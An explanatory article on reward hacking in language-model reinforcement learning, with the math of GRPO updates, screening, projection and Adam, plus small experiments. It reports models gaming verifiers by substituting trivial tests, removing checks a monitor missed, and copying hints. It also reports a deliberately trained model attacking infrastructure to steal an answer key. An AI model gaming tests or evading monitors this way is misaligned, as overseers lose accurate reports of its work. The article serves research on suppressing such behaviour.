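# Suppressing reward hacking by constraining policy gradient updates

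## Reward hacking and what goes into a policy gradient update

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score without accomplishing the task its designers intended. In language models it arises mostly during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded attempts. The obvious remedies target the reward, either by closing the loophole or by deducting points when a detector flags cheating. A newer family of methods leaves the reward as it is and constrains the update, the change the training algorithm makes to the model's parameters after each batch of attempts. Most of the direct evidence for these methods dates from December 2025 to November 2026 and comes from small and mid-sized open models.

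Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare two reward functions. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is the score that would measure the intended task exactly. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the outputs, which here is the language model. The pair of rewards is hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic beats one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy reward, but loses by 2 to 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards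 can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. If neither is constant, some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but the theorem doesn't establish whether training would ever make that change.

Language models often learn to exploit a proxy reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game in the form of a programming exercise. The prompt lists some integers and a target number, and supplies two functions: a solution function with the expression left blank, and a test function that checks the answer. The model must fill in the blank and return both functions. If the integers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22, an honest response writes 3 × 5 + 7. An automatic verifier accepts or rejects the response, which sets the proxy reward, but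 it only runs the returned solution against the returned test. A model can therefore hack the reward by returning a test that passes everything, along with any expression. With no countermeasure, the 8-billion-parameter model in this experiment learned to substitute a trivial test on most of its attempts.

Frontier models still hack too, at rates that depend heavily on the type of task and on whether one counts all attempts or only those that earn reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during training on a large family of coding environments, cheating earned reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent Claude models, a classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and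 Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. The rate of rewarded hacks matters more for training, since an attempt that earns nothing is not reinforced. Results were worse on computer-use tasks. Anthropic's audit found that around half of those environments encouraged hacking or made a hack readily available, and the model hacked about 15% of the time on new tasks of the same kind.

Outside evaluators have found that rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan measured rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. The evaluation group METR's estimate of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours,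 depending on how METR counted the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. The resulting model attacked third-party infrastructure in simulated security tests to steal an answer key. The checkpoint they started from never did anything similar.

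### From sampled responses to a step

Begin with a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the vector of the model's parameters, often billions of numbers long. The policy generates responses at random, and the verifier gives each response $y$ a reward $r(y)$. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that does so fastest, and a short piece of calculus, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, turns it into something that samples can estimate:

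$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The second equality holds because the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The expectation on the right is an average over the model's own responses, so a few sampled responses give a noisy estimate of it.

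The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the score vector of the response, written $s$ below. (The name comes from statistics and is unrelated to the reward.) Moving the parameters slightly along $s$ makes the response more likely, and moving them slightly the opposite way makes it less likely. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments the model writes in), so $s$ is also a sum over tokens.

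The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. The gradient does not pass through the verifier, which may be a program that runs some tests and returns a 1 or a 0. The gradient therefore carries no information about why a response passed, so the update reinforces a hack that passes just as it would a correct solution.

Weighting each response's score vector by its raw reward gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. If every reward were either 1 or 0, only successful responses would contribute to the update, and the estimate would vary widely depending on which responses were sampled. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward on the prompt. The difference between a response's reward and the baseline is its advantage, which replaces the reward as the weight on the score vector. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient as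 long as the baseline does not depend on the response. The probabilities of all possible responses always sum to one, so the expected score vector is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero.

Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Older ones train a second network to predict it. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning and which most of the experiments on constrained updates use, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and takes the group's mean reward. It usually divides by the group's standard deviation as well:

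$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, s_i .$$

Some implementations skip the division by the standard deviation, and some also divide each response's contribution by its length. An optimiser then turns the estimated gradient $g$ into a change in the parameters. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a small learning rate $\alpha$ and adds the result to the parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha g$.

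### A group of four

Suppose the model writes four responses to the arithmetic prompt. One solves it. One substitutes a trivial test. The other two leave the test alone and get the sum wrong. The verifier accepts the correct answer and the hack, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages come out as +1 for the correct answer, +1 for the hack, and −1 for each failure:

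$$g = \tfrac14\,(s_{\text{correct}} + s_{\text{hack}} - s_{\text{wrong},1} - s_{\text{wrong},2}).$$

An accepted hack gets the same weight in the update as an accepted correct answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the same equivalence for the whole policy. Expected reward is the probability of an accepted correct response plus the probability of an accepted hack, $p = p_G + p_H$, so any split with the same total gives the same reward. The verifier's acceptance rate can therefore rise while hacks make up a growing share of accepted responses. The weights don't favour correct responses over hacks, though the two may still grow in probability at different rates because their score vectors differ.

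The problem can be worse on a prompt that the model cannot yet solve. If one response hacks and three fail, the mean reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the hack's advantage is 1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a rare success, and here the only success is a hack. If all four responses hack, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the group neither reinforces nor discourages hacking.

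### Where a method can intervene

Several parts of the formula for $g$ can be changed, and the most convenient is the weight on each response. Gating means deciding whether, or how strongly, each response contributes to the update. Screening, the bluntest form of gating, gives flagged responses no weight. The flagging is usually done by a monitor, a classifier that labels responses as hacks and can make mistakes.

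A method can also change the direction of the summed gradient $g$. If a direction in parameter space is associated with hacking, the method can remove the component of $g$ along it. Alternatively, it can restrict $g$ to directions already known to be harmless.

An update also depends on which parameters the gradient reaches. Many experiments freeze the original model and train an adapter, a small set of new parameters added to it. Ward and colleagues use a technique called gradient routing. They add two adapters side by side, let flagged responses update only one of them, and switch that one off after training.

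The last property of an update that can be constrained is its size, which ordinary training already limits. GRPO uses a clipping rule from an older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). Once an update has moved the probability of a sampled response, or of a token in it, by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, the gradient from that response or token becomes zero. The rule compares the current policy with the one that generated the batch, so it has no effect on the first step after sampling, when the two are identical. It also treats hacks and correct answers alike. The KL penalty discourages the model's output distribution from moving away from that of a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for training reasoning models omit this penalty. Even when it is used, its ability to prevent hacking is limited.

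Some methods use the network's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads and writes. The difference between the average activations over hacks and over honest responses is a hacking direction, a vector that separates the two kinds of response. Ward and colleagues test a method that adds such a vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. One can also set each response's weight according to how far it lies along the direction. But one cannot subtract the hacking direction directly from $g$, because it is in activation space and $g$ is in parameter space.

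### Changing the reward and changing the update

The table shows the weight each of the four responses' score vectors would carry under different treatments if a monitor correctly flagged the hack.

| Treatment of the flagged hack | Correct | Hack | Wrong | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward cut to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Screened after computing advantages | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
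| Screened and left out of the mean | +1.33 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Cutting the reward turns the hack into a failure, so the update lowers its probability along with that of the other failures. Screening only stops the update from raising the hack's probability. If screening happens after the advantages are computed, the remaining weights sum to −1, and the update on balance lowers the probability of whatever the model sampled. Ward and colleagues avoid this in their routing method by taking the mean over unflagged responses alone, as in the table's last line, so that the weights on those responses again sum to zero.

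On these numbers the penalty looks better than screening, since it acts against the hack while screening is only neutral. Its weakness is that the monitor makes mistakes. A hack that the monitor misses keeps its reward of 1 while a hack that it catches drops to 0, so training favours the kinds of hack that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues deliberately created this situation with a monitor that caught every trivial test and no other sort of hack. Under a reward penalty the model stopped substituting trivial tests, but on about 26% of attempts it removed the check that stops an integer from appearing twice, which the monitor did not detect. Penalties of other sizes gave similar results.

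Leaving the reward unchanged does not by itself prevent reward hacking. Screening has the same problem in milder form, because a hack the monitor misses enters the update at full weight, while one it catches gets zero weight. Ward and colleagues say that when a monitor errs systematically, filtering out flagged responses fails just as penalising them does. The case for intervening in the update therefore has to be made separately for each method, and it is stronger for some than for others.

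Screening reweights whole responses, so on any single batch it produces the update that ordinary training would have produced from a different list of advantages. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. Let $V$ be the span of the batch's score vectors, meaning all the vectors that can be made by multiplying each response's score vector by a single weight and adding the results. The GRPO gradient lies in $V$, and so does the result of any scheme that reweights whole responses, however accurate the monitor. With four responses, $V$ has at most four dimensions out of billions. If the score vector of every accepted response contains some of the hack, reweighting can scale each vector but can't separate the hack from the rest of it. The rewards studied in the paper can move the update outside $V$ because they give different weights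 to different tokens of one response. Projection can also move it outside $V$.

### Projection

Projecting a gradient $g$ means splitting it into a part that lies in a chosen subspace and a part perpendicular to that subspace, then keeping one of the two. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, $U^\top g$ lists how far $g$ extends along each column. Multiplying this list by $U$ gives $UU^\top g$, the projection of $g$ onto the subspace. Subtracting that from $g$ leaves $g - UU^\top g$, the projection away from the subspace.

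A two-dimensional example shows how projection works. Suppose the subspace is the line along $u = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the gradient is $g = (2,\ 1)$. The component of $g$ along $u$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Projecting onto the line gives $2u = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, and projecting away from it leaves $(2, 1) - (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8,\ -0.6)$. These two pieces are perpendicular and add up to $g$. The update keeps $(0.8, -0.6)$ if $u$ is a hacking direction, or $(1.2, 1.6)$ if $u$ is a trusted direction, perhaps because training on clean data moved the weights along it.

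If $(2, 1)$ is the only score vector in the batch, every reweighting gives a multiple of $(2, 1)$. Neither projected vector is such a multiple, so changing the reward or using a monitor's verdict on the whole response could not have produced either one.

Projecting the weighted sum of score vectors gives the same result as projecting each vector separately and adding them with their original weights, so projection treats all responses alike. It may keep the useful part of a hack's gradient, such as better Python syntax, but it also removes any part of a correct answer's gradient that lies in the forbidden subspace. Whether the method works well therefore depends on how cleanly the subspace separates hacking from ability, and most of the work is in finding such a subspace.

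### What Adam does to a constrained gradient

So far the optimiser has been SGD, which steps directly along the gradient. Language model training mostly uses Adam or its variant AdamW. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes AdamW as a very common default at large scale. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients ($m$) and their squares ($v$), and moves the parameter in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Parameters whose gradients are usually small therefore get larger steps relative to those gradients. This speeds up training, but it can change the direction of a gradient that was deliberately shaped beforehand.

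Adam largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall size. If every gradient throughout training is multiplied by 0.1, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both shrink tenfold and the step stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, derives a stronger version in which each coordinate may have its own scaling factor and the steps still don't change. A method that suppresses hacking by uniformly shrinking gradient updates may therefore do almost nothing under Adam. The cancellation requires a steady factor, though. If the gradient is halved on a single step, $v$ barely changes, because it averages over perhaps a thousand steps, so nearly the whole reduction takes effect, spread by $m$ over the next ten steps or so. Changing the weights of individual responses also remains partly effective, since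 it alters the direction of the summed gradient as well as its length. Ward and colleagues encountered the cancellation when they doubled flagged responses' contribution to one adapter and zeroed it in the other. They solved this by computing $v$ from the gradient as it would have been without routing, so that the doubling and the zeroing kept their effect.

Adam also changes the update's direction, which is a more serious problem for projection. Suppose a method projects the gradient onto the line along $(10, 1)$ and gets $(10, 1)$ itself. On Adam's first step, $m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ equals its absolute value in each coordinate, so the step points along $(10/10,\ 1/1) = (1, 1)$, about 39 degrees away from the line. The step $(1, 1)$ has a component of 1.09 along the line and 0.90 perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular direction $(-1, 10)$ is the hacking direction, the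 step moves the model towards hacking nearly as much as it moves it along the line, even though the method had removed the hacking component from the gradient.

The example is extreme because it uses the first step and very unequal coordinates. In practice, the size of the leak depends on how uneven Adam's scaling is. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026), where the same problem arises in shrinking models to a fixed size, derives a bound on the leak that is proportional to that unevenness and is zero when all coordinates share one scale. *UP-MOPD* (2026), on training one model from several teachers, proves that a step can satisfy every constraint before such scaling and violate one after it. This doesn't mean that every AdamW step violates a constraint, so one has to check the particular step to find out.

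The most direct fix is to project Adam's parameter update instead of the gradient. Under SGD with a single learning rate, projecting either one gives the same step, but under Adam, only projecting the update keeps the step in the subspace. Another fix is to write the parameters as $\theta_0 + Uz$, where $\theta_0$ is a fixed starting point and $Uz$ is a combination of the allowed directions, and to train only the coefficients $z$. The parameters then stay in the permitted set however Adam changes $z$.

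Methods that select whole parameters, rather than directions that combine many parameters, mostly avoid this problem. A parameter whose gradient has always been zero has $m = 0$, which stays zero under any rescaling. AdamW's weight decay can still move the parameter unless it is frozen, because weight decay shrinks parameters regardless of their gradients. A parameter that received gradients before being masked will also keep moving for a while because of what remains in $m$.

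## Why ordinary updates can come to favour hacks

The verifier gives an accepted hack the same weight in the update as a correct answer, but equal weights don't guarantee equal growth. All responses depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing one changes the probability of the others. Two analyses from late 2026 work out when these side effects favour hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* follows the total probabilities of hacks and of correct answers under an idealised policy gradient. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trace how an update on one prompt changes the answers to other prompts. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check sets the reward.)

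### The growth condition

The first analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so every possible response belongs to exactly one of three groups, correct responses $G$, hacks $H$ or rejected responses $N$. The acceptance $p$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and the hacked share $q$ is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. Hacks therefore have probability $p_H = pq$ and correct responses have probability $p_G = p(1-q)$. For example, if $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$, 40% of responses are correct, 10% are hacks and 50% are rejected.

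The average score vector of the responses in each group, $s_G$, $s_H$ or $s_N$, is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. A small step along $s_H$ therefore makes hacks as a whole more likely.

The analysis replaces training with gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient of $p$, with no sampling noise. That gradient is

$$g = p_G s_G + p_H s_H = p\big[(1-q)s_G + q s_H\big].$$

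The hacked share grows when the ratio $p_H/p_G$ grows. The logarithm of that ratio changes at the rate $(s_H - s_G)\cdot g$, so the hacked share grows when $g$ has a larger dot product with $s_H$ than with $s_G$.

The sign of this rate also depends on the rejected responses. Since the expected score vector is zero, the three average score vectors, weighted by their groups' probabilities, sum to zero, and so $g = -(1-p)s_N$. Adding $(1-p)$ times the first expression for $g$ to $p$ times the second gives

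$$g = p(1-p)\big[(s_G - s_N) + q(s_H - s_G)\big],$$

and taking the dot product with $s_H - s_G$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive as long as all three groups have nonzero probability, so the hacked share grows exactly when leakage plus hack bias is greater than zero.

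Leakage measures how learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones affects hacks. It is positive if a step in that direction helps hacks more than it helps correct answers. Suppose most rejected programs fail because of bad formatting. Better formatting might help a trivial test more than an honest solution, because the honest solution also needs the right arithmetic. If most failures are arithmetic errors instead, learning to avoid them should help honest solutions more, which makes leakage negative.

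Hack bias is never negative. Hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, and that contribution reinforces whatever distinguishes them from correct answers. If the score vectors stay the same, hack bias grows with that share, so an increase in hacking can lead to further increases.

### An example in two dimensions

This example uses $p = 0.5$, $s_G = (1, 0)$ and $s_H = (0.5, 1)$. The weighted score vectors must sum to zero, so $s_N = -[(1-q)s_G + q s_H]$. The table shows the condition for two values of the hacked share.

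| Hacked share $q$ | $s_N$ | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (−0.9, −0.2) | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | (−0.75, −0.5) | −0.375 | 0.625 | +0.25 |

The hacked share shrinks at $q = 0.2$ and grows at $q = 0.5$. For these vectors the sum is $2.5q - 1$, so the tipping point is a hacked share of 0.4. In a real model the score vectors change during training, so the tipping point moves, and a growing share may later stop growing.

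Screening every hack out of the update removes hack bias but not leakage, so a hack that has enough in common with correct answers can still become more likely. Suppose a perfect monitor removes every hack from the update on a prompt, and the baseline is the mean reward of the remaining responses. The expected gradient is then proportional to $s_G - s_N$. At $q = 0.5$, the hacked share in the example would shrink instead of growing. The probability of a hack would still rise, because $s_H \cdot (s_G - s_N) = (0.5, 1)\cdot(1.75, 0.5) = 1.375$ is positive.

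### When reward rises and correctness falls

A growing hacked share doesn't necessarily mean that the model is getting worse at the task. The probability of a correct answer is $p(1-q)$, so it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_G}{dt} = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

Correctness falls when $p\,dq/dt$ exceeds $(1-q)\,dp/dt$, meaning that the shift towards hacks lowers correctness more than the rise in acceptance raises it. Under gradient flow, acceptance rises at the rate $\|g\|^2$, so whenever correctness is falling, the proxy reward is rising. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a training run contains an earlier policy and a later one with higher proxy reward but lower correctness if and only if the inequality holds at some moment during the run.

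In the two-dimensional example, the probability of a correct answer never falls, because $s_G \cdot g$ is positive for every $q$. If $s_H$ is changed to $(-1.5, 1)$, hacks and correct answers push the first coordinate in opposite directions. At $q = 0.5$ the gradient becomes $(-0.125, 0.25)$, so the probability of a correct answer falls at a rate of 0.031 while that of a hack rises at 0.109. The verifier measures only acceptance, which rises at 0.078.

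*Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests the theory in a contextual bandit, a problem in which the policy picks one response from a fixed list for each prompt. Each of the eight prompts has 48 responses, split evenly between the three groups, and the policy has only four trainable parameters, so the researchers can compute every gradient exactly. Three runs all start with an acceptance of 2/3 and a leakage of −1, but with different hacked shares.

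| Initial hacked share | Initial hack bias | Leakage plus hack bias | Correctness as reward rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rises throughout |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Falls throughout |

The middle run shows why the two conditions need to be separated. Its hacked share grew while correctness was still improving, so an evaluation early in training would have shown that the model had improved. Replacing the four-parameter policy with a small neural network gave the same three outcomes.

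What the model currently gets wrong affects whether training pushes it towards hacks, as well as how often it hacks at the start. The researchers kept the initial share of hacks at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses, which changed the leakage. At a leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. At −3, correctness and reward rose together throughout.

A language model experiment produced a much larger collapse. Qwen2-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and an incorrect beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness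 fell in all five runs. The researchers had first trained the model on demonstrations that included the hack, and hacks already made up 56% of accepted responses when GRPO began. The experiment therefore shows how a hack the model already knew became more common, but gives little evidence about how a model discovers one.

The growth condition is exact only for gradient flow with a fixed verifier and fixed prompts. Real training takes finite steps from noisy samples, usually with Adam. Finite steps alone made little difference in the bandit, where discrete updates with exact gradients stayed within roughly 0.01 of the flow. Reward and correctness still diverged in the language model run, which used sampled gradients and AdamW. But nobody can calculate $q$ from the reward alone, and the paper proves that verifier feedback is not enough, in general, to identify which accepted answers are wrong.

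### The KL optimum as a filter

Some of this drift occurs even with a single prompt. Suppose each possible response has its own free parameter and a softmax turns those parameters into probabilities. Li and colleagues show that under gradient flow the log-ratio of two accepted responses' probabilities then changes at the rate $(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are those probabilities and $V$ is the pass rate, the probability that the verifier accepts a response to that prompt. The more probable response therefore becomes even more probable relative to the other.

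*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes the same feedback in GRPO. A more probable answer appears in more samples and so receives more reinforcement, while a rare one may never appear. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups. The paper focuses on the loss of variety among correct answers, but the argument applies to any two answers that earn the same reward, including a correct answer and a hack. The feedback favours whichever the model is already more likely to produce.

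An objective with a KL penalty has an optimum without this effect. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Among all possible distributions, the one that maximises expected reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Every accepted response has $r = 1$, so the formula multiplies all of their probabilities by the same factor. The optimum therefore shifts probability from rejected to accepted responses but keeps the odds between any two accepted responses the same as in the reference model.

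Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer with probability 0.2, a hack with probability 0.1 and a rejected response with probability 0.7. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum gives them probabilities of about 0.51, 0.25 and 0.24. Correct answers are still twice as likely as hacks, so the hacked share on this prompt is still one third. But the model hacks two and a half times as often as before, only because the verifier accepts more of its responses.

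Training may not reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to accepted responses. Without any penalty, every policy that produces only accepted responses earns the maximum reward, even one that always repeats a single hack. A small penalty makes the filtered model the best of these policies, but a real network may be unable to represent it exactly, and acceptance then matters more than closeness to it. In Dymetman's five-response example, one policy has 93% acceptance and is at a distance of 0.07 from the filtered model, on a scale from 0 to 1, while another has 98% acceptance and is at a distance of 0.54. When $\beta$ is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective.

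The hacked share of accepted responses pooled across prompts can also rise when the share on each prompt hasn't changed. Suppose the reference model passes an easy prompt 90% of the time, always honestly, and a hard prompt 10% of the time, always by hacking. Hacks make up 10% of accepted responses overall. If training raises both pass rates to 100% and each prompt is still passed in the same way, hacks make up 50%. The $q$ in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* pools all prompts, so a rise in $q$ can come partly from this reweighting. Li and colleagues instead compute the hacked share separately for each prompt and average the results, which they call the hack fraction. Under perfect filtering, the hack fraction stays constant.

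### How one prompt's update reaches another

A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt can change the answers to all the others. Under gradient flow with $N$ equally weighted prompts, the log-probability of answer $h$ on prompt $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'}\sum_{y'} \pi(y'\mid x')\,\big[r(x',y') - V(x')\big]\; s(x,h)\cdot s(x',y').$$

Here $s(x,h)$ is the score vector of answer $h$ on prompt $x$, and the term in square brackets is the advantage of response $y'$ on prompt $x'$. If $s(x,h)$ and $s(x',y')$ have a positive dot product, reinforcing $y'$ on $x'$ also makes $h$ more likely on $x$. *TraPO* (2025), a method for training on partly labelled data, uses the same dot product to describe how a GRPO update on one question affects another. If each prompt had its own parameters, score vectors for different prompts would have a dot product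 of zero, and an update on one prompt would not affect another.

Consider only the terms in which the other prompt produces the same wrong answer $h$, and suppose their dot products are equal and positive. A prompt that accepts $h$ then raises the probability of $h$ on every prompt, with weight $1 - V$. A prompt that rejects $h$ lowers it on every prompt, with weight $V$, because a rejected answer scores below the baseline. Each effect is also proportional to the probability of $h$ on the prompt that causes it. If the pass rate is the same on all prompts, the net effect is to raise the probability of $h$ when more than a fraction $V$ of its total probability is on prompts that accept it.

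For example, take 64 prompts on which the wrong answer $h$ is equally likely and the pass rate is 0.5. If $h$ passes on 16 of them, the pushes add up to $16 \times 0.5 - 48 \times 0.5 = -16$, in arbitrary units, and $h$ becomes less likely. If it passes on 48, the total is +16 and $h$ becomes more likely. Once the pass rate reaches 0.9 later in training, the total for this second case becomes $48 \times 0.1 - 16 \times 0.9 = -9.6$. Training can therefore amplify a wrong answer early on and suppress it later.

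This calculation covers only one of the ways prompts affect each other. Li and colleagues used measured dot products to compute a more detailed version, and compared it with the exact effect of other prompts on the odds of a wrong answer relative to the correct one. The two had the same sign in 93% of comparisons averaged over prompts, but in only 70% of comparisons for individual prompts. The effects that the calculation leaves out were about as large as the one it covers.

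### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues built a task small enough to measure the effect directly and exactly. The prompts are the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9, and the only possible responses are the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. The researchers could list the probability of every response to every prompt at every step, so their measurements had no sampling error.

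The verifier accepts the correct product and, on each prompt, one designated wrong answer. The experiment varies how many prompts share a designated answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the verifier's error rate constant. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a mixture in which 3% of the examples demonstrated these wrong answers. It then answered correctly 44% of the time and had a hack fraction of 0.128.

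After 400 steps with Adam, the average hack fraction was 0.025 when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt and 0.160 when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. Most of the difference in hack fraction came from suppression of the hacks that worked on only one prompt. When all prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11, so the rise in the average above 0.128 is weak evidence of amplification at this learning rate.

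Larger steps gave much clearer amplification. The table lists the average change in the hack fraction from the starting model at several learning rates.

| Training method | Learning rate | Wrong answer works on one prompt | Wrong answer works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
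| Adam, exact gradient | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, eight samples per prompt | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO, eight samples per prompt | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO, eight samples per prompt | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |

In every row, hacking ended higher when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on more prompts. Whether it rose or fell relative to the starting model depended on the learning rate. The proxy reward was a poor indicator of how much hacking had increased. With Adam at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003, the verifier ended up accepting essentially every response in the 64-prompt case, but the hack fraction barely moved at the lower rate and rose by 0.6 at the higher one.

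The best evidence that shared parameters cause the difference comes from a control that gave each prompt its own copy of the same trained transformer, which then learned from that prompt alone. With shared parameters, the hack fraction rose by an average of 0.021 each time the number of prompts accepting the same answer doubled. With separate copies, the rise was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the separate copies reduced their hack fraction by 0.090 and reached 95.9% accuracy.

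A KL penalty moved the model towards the filter, which did not always help. When the hacks were wrong answers that worked on only one prompt, ordinary training reduced the hack fraction by 0.104. Adding a penalty of strength 0.3 preserved those hacks, leaving the fraction unchanged, and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The number of errors a verifier makes is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they do. Li and colleagues gave one model a verifier that accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt, as well as a different wrong answer for each prompt. They then compared two repairs that removed equally many errors. Removing the common answer led to accuracy 8 points higher than removing the separate ones at a learning rate of 0.001, and 38 points higher at 0.003.

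The experiment is simple, which limits how far these numbers generalize. A shared hack here is an identical two-digit string, whereas a language model may write one trick, such as weakening a test, in many different ways. The researchers also planted the wrong answers in advance.

### Do larger models behave this way?

Studies of language models trained on flawed verifiers differ on whether hacking grows. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random errors mostly just slow learning, provided the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. But the errors in a fixed test suite are systematic, because the suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

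In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, two of them specialised for code, for 400 GRPO steps on a test suite that accepted some wrong programs. The rate of accepted wrong programs stayed flat in two models and declined in the third, and the models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any response containing a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off below the level reached with an accurate verifier when the word was "Certainly", and fell to nearly zero when it was "python".

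Li and colleagues suggest that these studies may differ in how widely each hack works. The false positives in Zhang's suite belong to particular tasks, while replacing the test in Countdown-Code works on every prompt, so shared parameters should amplify test replacement more readily. This is still a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the relevant quantities in those models. Zhang's result also doesn't fit the hypothesis perfectly, because Zhang's false positives mostly held steady, while hacks that worked on only one prompt in the multiplication task mostly declined.

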